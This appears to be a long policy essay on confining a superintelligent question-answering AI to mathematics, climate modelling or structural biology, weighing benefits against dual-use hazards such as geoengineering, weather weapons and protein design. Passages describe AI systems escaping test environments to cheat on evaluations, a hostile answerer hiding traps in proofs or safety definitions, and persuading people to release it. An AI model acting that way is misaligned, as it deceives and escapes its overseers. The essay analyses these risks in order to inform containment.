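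A provability oracle would be an awkward tool for checking programs. Most programs contain errors, so it would usually output 0, which could mean that the program is faulty or only that the AI found no proof. Engineers would much prefer a corrected program with its proof, but then they would have to accept code from the answerer. Such code can satisfy a specification while also doing something else, such as leaking a password through the timing of its replies.

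Verification also protects only what the specification covers. The seL4 proof assumes that the processor behaves as documented, and in 2018 researchers revealed that most modern processors could leak secrets through side effects of the techniques that make them faster. Still, experience with verified software is encouraging. Researchers at the University of Utah found errors in every compiler they tested (compilers translate code for the machine). In CompCert, which has a proof of correctness, they found errors only in parts the proof did not cover, even after testing it for about six years of processor time.

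The benefits would be large but probably well short of an industrial revolution. One estimate put the CrowdStrike failure's direct cost to the largest US companies at $5.4 billion, about 0.02 percent of US output that year. Even if verification prevented a hundred failures of that size every year, it would save only about 2 percent of output.

### Better algorithms, and tools for physics and engineering

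A better algorithm can spread further than a proof about existing software, because anyone with a computer can use it. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, is a good example. For a signal with a million points, it takes about 20 million steps, while the obvious method takes about 10^12. James Cooley and John Tukey published it in 1965, and mobile phones, medical scanners and digital music came to depend on it.

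Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out a version of the fast Fourier transform by about 1805, for calculating the orbits of asteroids. It stayed almost unknown and had little use without computers. A mathematical answerer in 1805 could have supplied the algorithm, but not the computers that later made it valuable.

Computers that can run new algorithms already exist today, so the algorithms can be useful much sooner. In 2006 Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and others proved that a computer can often reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than engineers had thought necessary. About ten years later, manufacturers were selling faster MRI scanners based on this idea. An answerer that produced many such results could have broad economic effects. Google's AlphaEvolve has already found modest savings in computing.

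An answerer confined to mathematics could still solve problems in physics and engineering, which would make it more useful and less confined than its label suggests. It could take the equations as given and return solutions with guaranteed limits on the error. Engineers already use computer algebra systems such as Mathematica to manipulate formulas, but these programs sometimes return wrong answers without warning. Pairing them with a proof checker would remove that risk. A more capable system might find much faster ways to simulate turbulence or the behaviour of electrons in a new material.

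Mathematics cannot supply measurements. A proof can establish that a beam will hold if the steel has a certain strength, but someone still has to test the steel. Better mathematics could greatly speed up a project held back by simulation, but it would do much less for one delayed by building a factory or running a clinical trial.

### What would settling P versus NP do?

If any single mathematical answer could transform the economy, a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems is the obvious candidate. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P contains those it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

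A delivery driver with 30 stops, for example, can visit them in about 2.7 × 10^32 different orders. Checking that one route is under 100 kilometres takes a moment, but no known method is guaranteed to find such a route quickly as the number of stops grows. Airline scheduling and chip layout include problems of the same kind. Finding a proof of limited length is another, as Kurt Gödel pointed out in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. A practical algorithm for these problems would therefore largely automate the search for proofs. It could also find the smallest program that fits a body of data, which might make AI far more capable. It would also break most public-key encryption.

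Logistics would gain less than proofs, design and machine learning, where current methods are much further from the best possible answer. Existing logistics software can't guarantee a fast answer in every case, but it often does very well in practice. In 2006 researchers found the provably shortest tour of 85,900 points. A delivery company whose routes are already within 1 percent of the best has little left to save.

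A proof about P and NP might not supply such an algorithm. Most experts think P and NP are different, as did 88 percent of respondents to a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch. Proving this would confirm that no fast general method exists, which programmers already assume. The experts could be wrong, since most also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis before OpenAI refuted it this year. That refutation leaves P versus NP open.

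If P and NP turned out to be equal, the proof might still be useless in practice:

- The power could be enormous. A method that takes n^100 steps counts as fast, but for a problem of size 10 it would need 10^100 steps.
- The proof might show that a fast method exists without identifying it. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's work on networks guarantees a fast test for whether a network can sit in space with none of its loops knotted, but it doesn't supply the test.

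In the second case, people already have a suitable method, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. It runs every possible program in turn, giving shorter ones more time, and checks whatever they output. If P equals NP, Levin's method finds solutions in few enough steps to count as fast in theory. But if the shortest good program is 1,000 bits long, the method is slower than that program by a factor of about 2^1000. If a provability oracle returned 1 for "P equals NP", people would learn only that a method they already had, and that is too slow to use, is fast in theory.

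AI has made some progress on related questions. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* singled out an OpenAI result about the permanent, a number calculated from an n × n grid of numbers. The result shows that this calculation needs at least about n² log log n arithmetic steps. For a grid with 1,000 rows, that is a few million steps, while the best known methods need around 2^1000. Several readers replied that the proof mostly applied known techniques. Settling the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP would require showing that the number of steps grows faster than every fixed power of n.

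### Is a proof worth having if nobody understands it?

Many mathematicians would object to judging the machine by its practical uses. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Someone who solved a famous problem usually had a new idea, which others then discussed, simplified and eventually put in textbooks. The medallists fear that producing "true/false" statements ever faster could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas.

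Their argument is partly practical. They say that some mathematical ideas become tools for everyone after decades or centuries, and that AI's ideas will never come fully alive unless mathematicians develop them. The Riemann proof shows how much of this work remains. The same fact check quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt: "No human understands it yet." Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the argument, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

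Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, takes the opposite view in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Nguyen argues that if discovering truths has value in itself, mathematicians should welcome machines that find and confirm them. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but blames mathematicians' own institutions, which have long rewarded people for how many papers they publish.

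In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) places mathematicians on a spectrum. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others try to understand in order to solve problems, and he doesn't think either group is wrong. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", to reward people for making results intelligible.

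A provability oracle like Alice's would give Nguyen much of what he values, a growing stock of confirmed truths, but would give the medallists almost nothing. Nguyen seems right about verified software, where users benefit from a proof even if nobody reads it. The medallists' case is stronger for results like the Riemann hypothesis, which most experts already believe. An answerer that released its proofs could serve both and would transform mathematics by either standard, though the medallists fear the change would be for the worse.

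### Could it protect the world from other AI?

Bob's demand is much harder to meet. Some researchers hope to prove AI systems safe in the way that Klein's team proved seL4 correct, and Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that this is the only path to controllable AI of human level or above. A powerful theorem prover would remove one of the main obstacles, though someone would still have to specify what to prove. The engineer in the sorting example could do that in a line, but nobody has a precise definition of "does what people want" or "never causes a catastrophe".

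MIRI's own work supports Bob's view. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. They had to find a good definition of "sensible", and chose this one: no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from the probabilities while risking only a limited loss. A provability oracle could have checked that such a method exists, but only after they had thought of the definition.

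If the answerer proposed the definitions too, people would have to judge whether each one matched what they meant, and a proof checker can't help with that. Bob's fear of a hidden trap applies fully here, because a hostile answerer could offer a definition of safety that looks right but has an exception nobody notices.

Formal verification offers more modest protection that doesn't require a definition of good behaviour. Engineers know how to write statements such as "This program cannot send data outside its container." Aaronson wrote in August that several AI systems had broken out of their test environments and hacked into servers, apparently to cheat on evaluations. Software with a proof of isolation would make such escapes harder, and hospitals and power companies could use verified software to resist AI-run attacks. But an AI could still persuade a person to let it out, and the proof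 wouldn't constrain a developer who chose not to use the software. The answerer might also help that developer by making AI training cheaper.

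## What are the hazards and benefits of climate modelling?

Climate models combine measurements of the Earth with the same equations of fluid motion that engineers use for aircraft. An AI confined to climate modelling could therefore tell people how the climate is likely to change where they live, which an AI confined to mathematics could not.

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into boxes. It starts with the temperature, wind, moisture and other conditions in each box, calculates how they will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation for a century or more of simulated time. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) uses a version of E3SM, a US Department of Energy model, in which the boxes of air are about one degree of latitude across, or roughly 110 kilometres, so a whole thunderstorm fits inside one.

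Modellers therefore have to represent clouds with approximate rules, and differences between these rules are the main reason that models project different amounts of future warming. Smaller boxes would help, but halving their width takes about eight times as much computing, because there are four times as many columns of air and the time steps must be half as long. Going from 100 kilometres to 1 would take about a million times as much.

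A superintelligent answerer might use existing satellite records to find much better rules for modelling clouds. It could also improve predictions for single regions, where models sometimes differ on whether rainfall will rise or fall. Tipping points would be harder to predict. These are thresholds beyond which a change, such as the loss of an ice sheet, sustains itself. Nobody has watched an ice sheet collapse, and continuous measurements of the Atlantic's main overturning current began only in 2004, so even a perfect reasoner would have little evidence.

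The quickest gains may come from emulators, machine-learning programs that imitate a climate model using a fraction of the computing power. *FloeNet* (2026), a paper on a sea-ice emulator, explains that such programs can run on a home computer and allow hundreds or thousands more experiments than a traditional model. But an emulator trained on the past may fail in a climate unlike the past. Researchers can test for this by comparing the emulator with a full physics model at higher carbon dioxide levels, though the physics model may be wrong too. They can't fully check a projection for 2080 until that year, whereas they can check a weather forecast within days.

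### How good are AI forecasts in 2026?

AI has already improved weather forecasting a great deal. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the company's WeatherNext model predicts cyclones three days ahead as accurately, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead, an improvement that would normally take meteorologists about a decade. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so forecasters can examine 1,000 possible futures for each storm, including rare and severe ones.

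*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares DeepMind's model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. By early September, the model's five-day predictions of storms' paths were up to 30 percent more accurate than the official ones. Its path predictions had also been more accurate at most time ranges in 2025. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength, where a method that blends several models did better than either.

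Official forecasters give up some accuracy to keep their predictions steady, because it is hard to plan a city's evacuation around a forecast that swings every six hours. The forecasts from DeepMind's model swung erratically before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, although the model's average error was lower than the official forecasters'. The model was steadier in October, when Hurricane Isaias approached the US Gulf coast. Conventional models first forecast a track towards Louisiana, but DeepMind's predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the storm came ashore there.

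Google has released the model for anyone to use, so a superintelligent answerer's only benefit would be what it added to free tools like this one.

### What is better information worth?

According to Google DeepMind, tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people and caused $1.4 trillion in losses over the past 50 years. That averages at least 14,000 deaths and $28 billion a year. An extra day's warning can prevent many of these deaths but little of the damage to buildings. If better forecasts prevented one death in ten, they would save about 1,400 lives a year.

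Economists have measured some of these benefits. Renato Molina and Ivan Rudik estimated in 2024 that improvements in US forecasts since 2007 had cut the total cost of hurricanes by about 19 percent, or roughly $5 billion per hurricane. Everyday forecasts also help people prepare for heat and cold. Jeffrey Shrader, Laura Bakkensen and Derek Lemoine calculated in 2023 that making US temperature forecasts 50 percent more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year.

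Estimates for long-term climate information are far larger. Chris Hope, an economist at the University of Cambridge, estimated that roughly halving the range of uncertainty about the transient climate response would be worth $10.3 trillion, about a seventh of the world's annual output at the time. The transient climate response is how much the world has warmed by the time carbon dioxide doubles, if it rises by 1 percent a year. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015) rounds the estimate to $10 trillion, and Cooke et al. quote the exact figure in a paper on the value of climate observations.

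Hope used an economic model called PAGE09 to find the best path for emissions with and without the new information. The information was worth $10.3 trillion if it arrived in time for governments to adjust emissions in 2020, and only slightly less, $9.7 trillion, if it arrived by 2030.

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose low and high warming are equally likely, and the total costs of climate damage and emissions cuts, in trillions of dollars, are as follows:

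| Policy | Cost if warming is low | Cost if warming is high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle cuts | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Steep cuts | 20 | 30 | 25 |

A government that doesn't know whether warming will be low or high should choose steep emissions cuts, at an average cost of $25 trillion. If it knew in advance, it would choose gentle cuts for low warming and steep cuts for high warming. The average cost would fall to $20 trillion, so the information is worth $5 trillion.

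The result also depends on how heavily future benefits are discounted. In one set of estimates, a proposed satellite system that would measure warming more accurately was worth $11.7 trillion at a discount rate of 3 percent a year and $3.1 trillion at 5 percent.

### Is policy the real bottleneck?

All these calculations assume that governments act on what they learn. Cooke et al. (2015) assume that evidence of rapid warming would trigger a change in climate policy, and that evidence of slow warming could spare countries unnecessary cuts. In the example above, a government that would make only gentle cuts regardless of the evidence would gain nothing from the information. But if it made gentle cuts now and would switch to steep ones on proof of high warming, its average cost would fall from $35 trillion to $20 trillion. The information would be worth $15 trillion to this government, three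 times its value to the sensible government.

Scientists have since come close to the improvement that Hope imagined. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, judged that the transient climate response was likely between 1.0 and 2.5 degrees Celsius. In 2021 it narrowed that range to between 1.4 and 2.2 degrees, about half as wide. Few governments, if any, seem to have changed their emissions targets as a result.

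The longer record is also discouraging. A US panel estimated in 1979 that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by about 3 degrees, which is still the IPCC's best estimate. Annual emissions from fossil fuels have nearly doubled since then. In ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby*, the meteorologist Jagadish Shukla, who attended the 2015 climate conference in Paris, recalls that nobody there disputed the science, and that the trouble came afterwards, when countries held elections.

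The objection is therefore strong for the $10 trillion, most of which depends on national emissions policy. It is weaker for decisions that a city or a company can make alone, such as how high to build a sea wall or which crops to plant. Even hurricane warnings help only if someone acts on them. Indian forecasters warned Myanmar about two days before Cyclone Nargis struck in 2008, but about 138,000 people died or went missing.

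### Solar geoengineering

Better climate models would also make it easier to plan solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, usually with fine particles spread high in the atmosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did this naturally and cooled the world by about half a degree the following year. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a deliberate programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford.

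The particles would probably also change rainfall, and present models cannot reliably predict which countries would be worse off. This uncertainty is one reason for a government to hesitate before acting alone. An answerer that removed it could show a government how to cool its own summers while weakening the monsoon elsewhere. If the programme then stopped suddenly, much of the warming it had masked would return within a decade or two, so other countries might come to depend on whoever ran it.

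The same knowledge would help the countries at risk show in advance what a plan would do to them, and a government that went ahead would then find it harder to deny responsibility. Some people would count better planning as a benefit, because a badly designed programme might be worse than a well-designed one. A programme would also take years of visible flights, which would give opponents far more time to respond than the release of a pathogen would.

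An operator who wanted to block questions about geoengineering but allow those about climate science would have trouble separating the two. A volcanologist might ask how a large eruption would affect rainfall in India, and the answer would be equally useful to a geoengineer.

### Weather as a weapon

Governments have tried to use the weather in war. *Ecological Militarism* (2018) describes how American military planners of the early Cold War hoped to control the climate with cloud seeding and even atomic bombs, but struggled with the scale. From 1967 to 1972, US aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the monsoon and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. They flew about 2,600 missions, but nobody established how much extra rain fell.

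The ENMOD treaty of 1977 bans the hostile use of environmental modification with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects against another member state. It allows peaceful uses and doesn't restrict research. A government that damaged its neighbours' rainfall while trying to cool the planet could argue that the treaty did not apply.

Armies have given up little under the ban so far, because cloud seeding is a weak weapon. A superintelligent answerer might change that. Weather is chaotic, so tiny differences grow into large ones. This is why detailed forecasts fail after about two weeks, but it also means that a small push in the right place could in principle move a storm. In the early 2000s, Ross Hoffman and colleagues found changes to the atmosphere that steered a simulated hurricane away from a Hawaiian island. Making those changes to the real atmosphere would have taken far more energy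 than anyone could deliver. An answerer might find much smaller changes, but using them would still require extremely precise measurements and a way to alter the air on time.

### Particles in the air

Emergency planners need to know where the wind will carry smoke, radioactive dust or a leaking chemical, and an attacker could use the same knowledge. According to *Entangled histories* (Edwards, 2012), the systems that tracked radiation from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident descend directly from ones built to trace fallout from weapons tests. Public agencies already share software for such forecasts, so a routine answer from the AI would add little harm and barely raise the field's dual-use density. A large improvement in predicting how particles spread through a city would be more worrying.

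An operator could reduce this hazard by limiting how much detail the answerer gives. Particles in a city move with winds that vary from street to street, while a single box in a climate model may be larger than the city. DeepMind's cyclone model needs data only on a grid of 28 by 28 kilometres, so a limit at about that scale could preserve much of the benefit of hurricane forecasting, though it would rule out flood warnings for a single valley.

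### Weapons laboratories and climate science

Climate science and nuclear weapons research developed together. Edwards explains that the earliest global climate models used numerical methods very similar to those weapons designers had devised to study shock waves. Scientists also learned how carbon moves through the air and oceans partly by tracking radioactive carbon. John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, led the group that made the first computer weather forecast in 1950. They used ENIAC, whose first major task had been a hydrogen bomb calculation.

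In these examples, knowledge passed mostly from weapons research to climate modelling. It could pass the other way if an answerer found a much faster way to simulate fluids, although a weapons programme would still need nuclear material. Computing helps most once a programme has that material, by reducing the number of physical tests. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) cites a US Energy Department study which found that weapons programmes in China, India and Pakistan could benefit from faster computers.

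### The Cray supercomputer in Delhi

In the 1980s the United States tried to confine a general-purpose machine to one safe science. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi told President Reagan in 1985 that India needed a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* described a machine that could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while weaker ones took more than 150 hours. The same machine could also be used to design nuclear weapons and break codes. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and American officials also feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union.

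The US government began by limiting the machine's power. India had wanted the two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but settled in October 1987 for the single-processor X-MP/14 (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). The next month, an Indian minister told parliament's upper house that the smaller model contained exactly the same technology (Rajya Sabha, 1987). The limit therefore made forbidden work slower but still possible.

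India also had to use the machine only for weather forecasting and surround it with fences and armed guards. *Truth bombs about climate change* (Modi, 2025), a review of Shukla's memoir, says that only Cray employees and American citizens could enter, except for Shukla, who then worked at the University of Maryland. These terms seem stricter than the draft of December 1986, in which the United States had reportedly stopped insisting that Americans operate the computer. *Fray over Cray*, by Martin and Raghuram, says that the computer remained under direct US security until 1994.

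The controls seem to have worked. In 1992 the Indian press reported that guards had turned away engineers who wanted the computer for urgent calculations on combat aircraft and missiles. *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), which reprints a 1993 newspaper article, says that Cray officials cited these reports as proof that the safeguards were adequate. Cray had a motive to say so because it wanted to sell more machines, but the reports are more credible because they came from Indians who were complaining about the restrictions.

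It is easier to check who uses a supercomputer than what its calculations are for. Gary Milhollin, who ran a group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, made this point about proposed supercomputer sales in The Washington Post (1990). He doubted that inspectors could detect cheating, because simulating airflow around an aircraft requires basically the same computation as simulating it around a missile. A buyer's stated purpose may not help either. In a later case, Russia's atomic energy ministry said it wanted American supercomputers for environmental modelling, but in 1996 its minister admitted that one would help check the reliability of nuclear weapons. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* reports that the United States refused the sale.

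India got some of the benefit it had wanted. Montek Singh Ahluwalia, a former senior Indian official, said at a discussion of Shukla's book that forecasts before 1989 were unreliable and that better models would have been impossible without such a computer.

But India also found a way around the limits. It agreed to buy a second Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, then gave up in December 1992 after a two-year American dispute over safeguards. By then the Indian government had spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, PARAM, which linked many ordinary processors. Within a few years the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had failed to get. India's nuclear research centre and a defence laboratory built their own machines because the United States had barred them from using the Cray.

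In March 1998 India unveiled the PARAM 10000 supercomputer. An adviser to its makers said it could simulate nuclear explosions and missile launches, according to Outlook India's *100,000,000,000 Barks And Bytes*. India tested nuclear weapons that May, though nothing shows the tests depended on PARAM. The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998) reported that American companies had meanwhile sold powerful computers to the same institute in Bangalore.

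Milhollin still thought the refusal was right, because a rival's ability to build a weaker tool is no reason to sell it a better one. The most advanced Crays were still far ahead of PARAM, and the restrictions may have slowed India's weapons work by an unknown amount. The restrictions also gave India a reason to build computers that no foreign government controlled.

An answerer's operator would be better placed than the guards in Delhi, because it could read every question and keep the machine on its own premises. It would still struggle to tell a harmless fluid calculation from a dangerous one. The restriction could also lose its force as other systems improve, which is how the American export rules were weakened. In 1993 the US government raised the performance threshold in its definition of a supercomputer about tenfold, and Johnston (1998) observes in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the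 High Performance Computer Sector* that desktop computers of the 1990s matched the supercomputers of the 1980s. If unrestricted AI systems catch up as quickly, keeping an answerer to climate science would delay the spread of dangerous help by a few years at most.

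## Which branches of structural biology could be opened?

Structural biologists study the three-dimensional shapes of the large molecules in living things, especially proteins. A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. For example, collagen forms the tough ropes in skin and tendons, and haemoglobin has pockets that carry oxygen.

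An operator would probably close the life sciences first. Structural biology is a life science, unlike mathematics and climate modelling, so opening it means dividing a hazardous field into parts.

### Shape, binding and design

Structural biology can be divided by task, and the most basic task is finding a molecule's shape. Researchers once had to find a protein's shape entirely by experiment, often by firing X-rays at crystals of it, and a single structure could take years. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the protein's amino acids, often within minutes. It learned from experimental structures of about 200,000 proteins, according to *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body.

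Another task is predicting which other molecules will bind, or stick, to a protein and where. Most drugs work by binding to a protein and changing what it does. The most ambitious task is designing new molecules, such as a protein that binds to a chosen spot on a cancer cell.

Predicting a protein's shape is generally less hazardous than predicting what binds to it, and designing a new protein is generally the most hazardous of the three. A predicted shape describes something that already exists, and a person who wanted to misuse it would still have to work out how. A binding prediction is closer to an effect on the body, and poisons often work in the same way as drugs. Warfarin, for example, is both a common blood thinner and a rat poison. A designed protein may be something nobody has prepared for. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20^100, or about 10^130, possible sequences, and evolution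 has produced almost none of them, so a new protein may not be on any list of dangerous substances.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes a similar distinction. It focuses on tools that help people design or engineer biological material or plan experiments, and mostly leaves out those that only classify or interpret data.

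Prediction and design are hard to separate in practice, because users who can get an accurate shape prediction for any protein sequence can keep altering the sequence until they find one with the shape they want. An operator that refused design requests would therefore also have to limit which sequences users could submit, for instance to those of proteins already found in nature.

### Which tools worry the assessors?

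The most systematic comparison of biological AI tools is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in 2025. A presentation by Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, sets out the method:

1. The assessors defined eight categories of tool.
2. They searched for tools in those categories and found 1,131, from 76 countries.
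3. They narrowed these to 57 state-of-the-art tools.
4. They graded each of the 57 on what it could contribute to misuse, and on how mature and available it was.
5. They combined the grades into one score.

Protein engineering and small biomolecule design are the two categories closest to structural biology. A third, immune-system modelling and vaccine design, partly overlaps with it. The other five are viral vector design, genome design, predicting the properties of pathogens, predicting how pathogens interact with their hosts, and planning and automating experiments.

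Of the 57 tools, 13 (23 percent) were rated Red, the highest level of concern. Fifteen (26 percent) were rated Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5 percent) were fully open source, and only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

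The index rates how much harm a tool could do if misused, not how often its answers would be hazardous, so these percentages are not dual-use densities. Biologists might use a tool rated Red harmlessly 999 times in 1,000. The score also depends on the tool's availability, which the operator of a question-answering AI can control.

The index also complicates the ranking by task. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that several Red tools had functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Predicting such mutations involves no design, yet it is plainly more hazardous than designing a new enzyme for washing powder. Hazard therefore rises from shape prediction to design only when the molecule stays the same, so an operator has to consider the molecule as well as the task.

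RAND is now building the observatory to replace the index with continuously updated assessments. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will see the details. This precaution is sensible because a detailed public ranking of the most dangerous tools would be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

### What the tools could do in 2025

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a National Academies report from March 2025, found that AI tools could design relatively simple things such as individual molecules, including toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. A virus has many parts that must work together inside a living cell, and the report found that AI models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease.

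*Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Structural biology is therefore one of the subjects where an AI can learn most from existing data. A superintelligent AI would get more out of the same data, but it could not deduce the results of experiments that nobody has done.

Part of the report's conclusion about viruses was out of date within months, when researchers used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses are among the simplest known and don't infect people. ScienceBlog reports that 16 of the designs worked, about 5.6 percent of those tested. This is still far from designing a virus that infects people.

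### Protein design without a specialist tool

General-purpose models have started to design proteins, which is the larger change for confinement. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described laboratory tests of small proteins that GPT-6.2 had designed to bind five human proteins. For one target, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the model proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow that fit.

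A partner company, Onava, tested 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9 percent) bound to their targets. More than half of the successes were for one target, and another target had only one success. RFdiffusion, a specialist design program, achieved 19 percent in its original paper, on a partly different set of targets. Even the lower rate is useful, because if each design has a 10.9 percent chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 26 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that binds.

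Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that GPT-6.2 proposed the proteins' shapes but still relied on specialist models, one to choose the amino acids and two to screen the candidates. The general models did better when they had a known protein to start from. They rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound. These results don't show that the proteins would work as medicines, because OpenAI published no data on potency or toxicity.

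OpenAI's models were weakest at the least hazardous task, predicting a protein's whole shape from its sequence. The best internal model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the specialist program ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. But on a standard test of how small molecules fit into proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93 percent and the specialist DiffDock-L scored 50 percent. Memorised public structures may have inflated some of OpenAI's scores. General models evidently don't acquire these abilities in order of hazard, so an operator can't assume that a system that predicts shapes poorly is also poor at binding or design.

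General models can also do the work of specialist tools. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and at protein-design work. An operator therefore can't rely on withholding design software to stop a capable answerer from designing proteins, because an answerer that can write code may be able to write the software too.

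Progress since the summer has been less dramatic. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biology and no distinct jump. It also found that an early version of the model, without OpenAI's separate classifiers, rarely refused one type of hazardous request. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, and all the versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout. This is a good reason not to rely on the answerer's own refusals.

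### Can an operator divide the field by protein?

An operator could also divide the field by molecule. It might allow questions about rubisco, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon dioxide, and about human structural proteins such as collagen and keratin, but refuse questions about toxins and the surface proteins of viruses. The permitted molecules are worth studying, since a better understanding of rubisco might help raise crop yields, and faults in collagen cause most cases of brittle bone disease.

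The US list of select agents and toxins could serve as a starting point. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that the select agent rules are the only federal biosecurity rules with enforceable legal penalties. BABL AI's *AI Report Warns Falling Barriers Could Put Bioterrorism Within Reach* puts the list at 63 entries and cites a policy report's warning that such rules work only until a design tool creates a dangerous agent that isn't on the list.

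Broad labels would be a poor way to decide which branches to open. A rule that opened "plant enzymes" would allow questions about ricin, a poison. If the rule also closed "viral surface proteins", it would be unclear whether questions about syncytin were allowed, because syncytin is a human protein that helps form the placenta but descends from a surface protein of an ancient virus.

A list of individually approved proteins avoids both problems. Software can compare each submitted sequence with the list and reject anything that doesn't match exactly, so nobody has to judge whether an unfamiliar protein looks dangerous. Requiring an exact match also stops users from altering a sequence step by step until it does something new.

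Researchers who study inherited disease need to ask about mutations, but the operator could add these to the list. A protein with 300 amino acids has only 300 × 19 = 5,700 versions that differ at one position. Across all human proteins, one-letter changes in DNA can cause about 71 million different single amino acid changes. Google DeepMind has already published predictions for all of them, so a list of that size is practical.

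Closing toxins and viral proteins to the AI would mean losing serious medical benefits, because people need to understand these molecules to defend against them. Vaccines against RSV, a virus that can be deadly to infants and old people, became possible after researchers worked out the shape of its surface protein and found a way to hold that shape steady. Snakebites kill roughly 100,000 people a year, and in 2025 a team that included the protein designer David Baker reported new proteins that protected mice from snake toxins. The team had to know the toxins' shapes to design these proteins.

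Trusted access suits these cases better than a complete ban. A cautious operator might combine the division by task with the division by molecule as follows:

| Molecules | Finding the shape | Predicting binding | Designing something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collagen, rubisco and other approved proteins | Open | Vetted users | Approved projects only |
| Human proteins that drugs act on | Open | Vetted users | Vetted users |
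| Toxins and viral surface proteins | Vetted users | Vetted users | Approved defensive projects only |

The bottom left entry matters least, because the public archives already contain the shapes of many toxins and viral proteins, and an answer that repeats them adds little harm. The entries for binding matter much more, because a binding question involves two molecules, and the second can be dangerous even if the protein is approved.

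### What happened when Evo 2 left out viruses

Evo 2 is a real test of dividing biology by organism. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built this DNA model with the chip company Nvidia and several universities. It is trained to predict the next letter of a genome, much as a language model predicts the next word. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes it as the largest fully open biological AI model at its release in February 2025.

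*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model trained on DNA. As a safety measure, the team left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. The largest version of the model still trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA.

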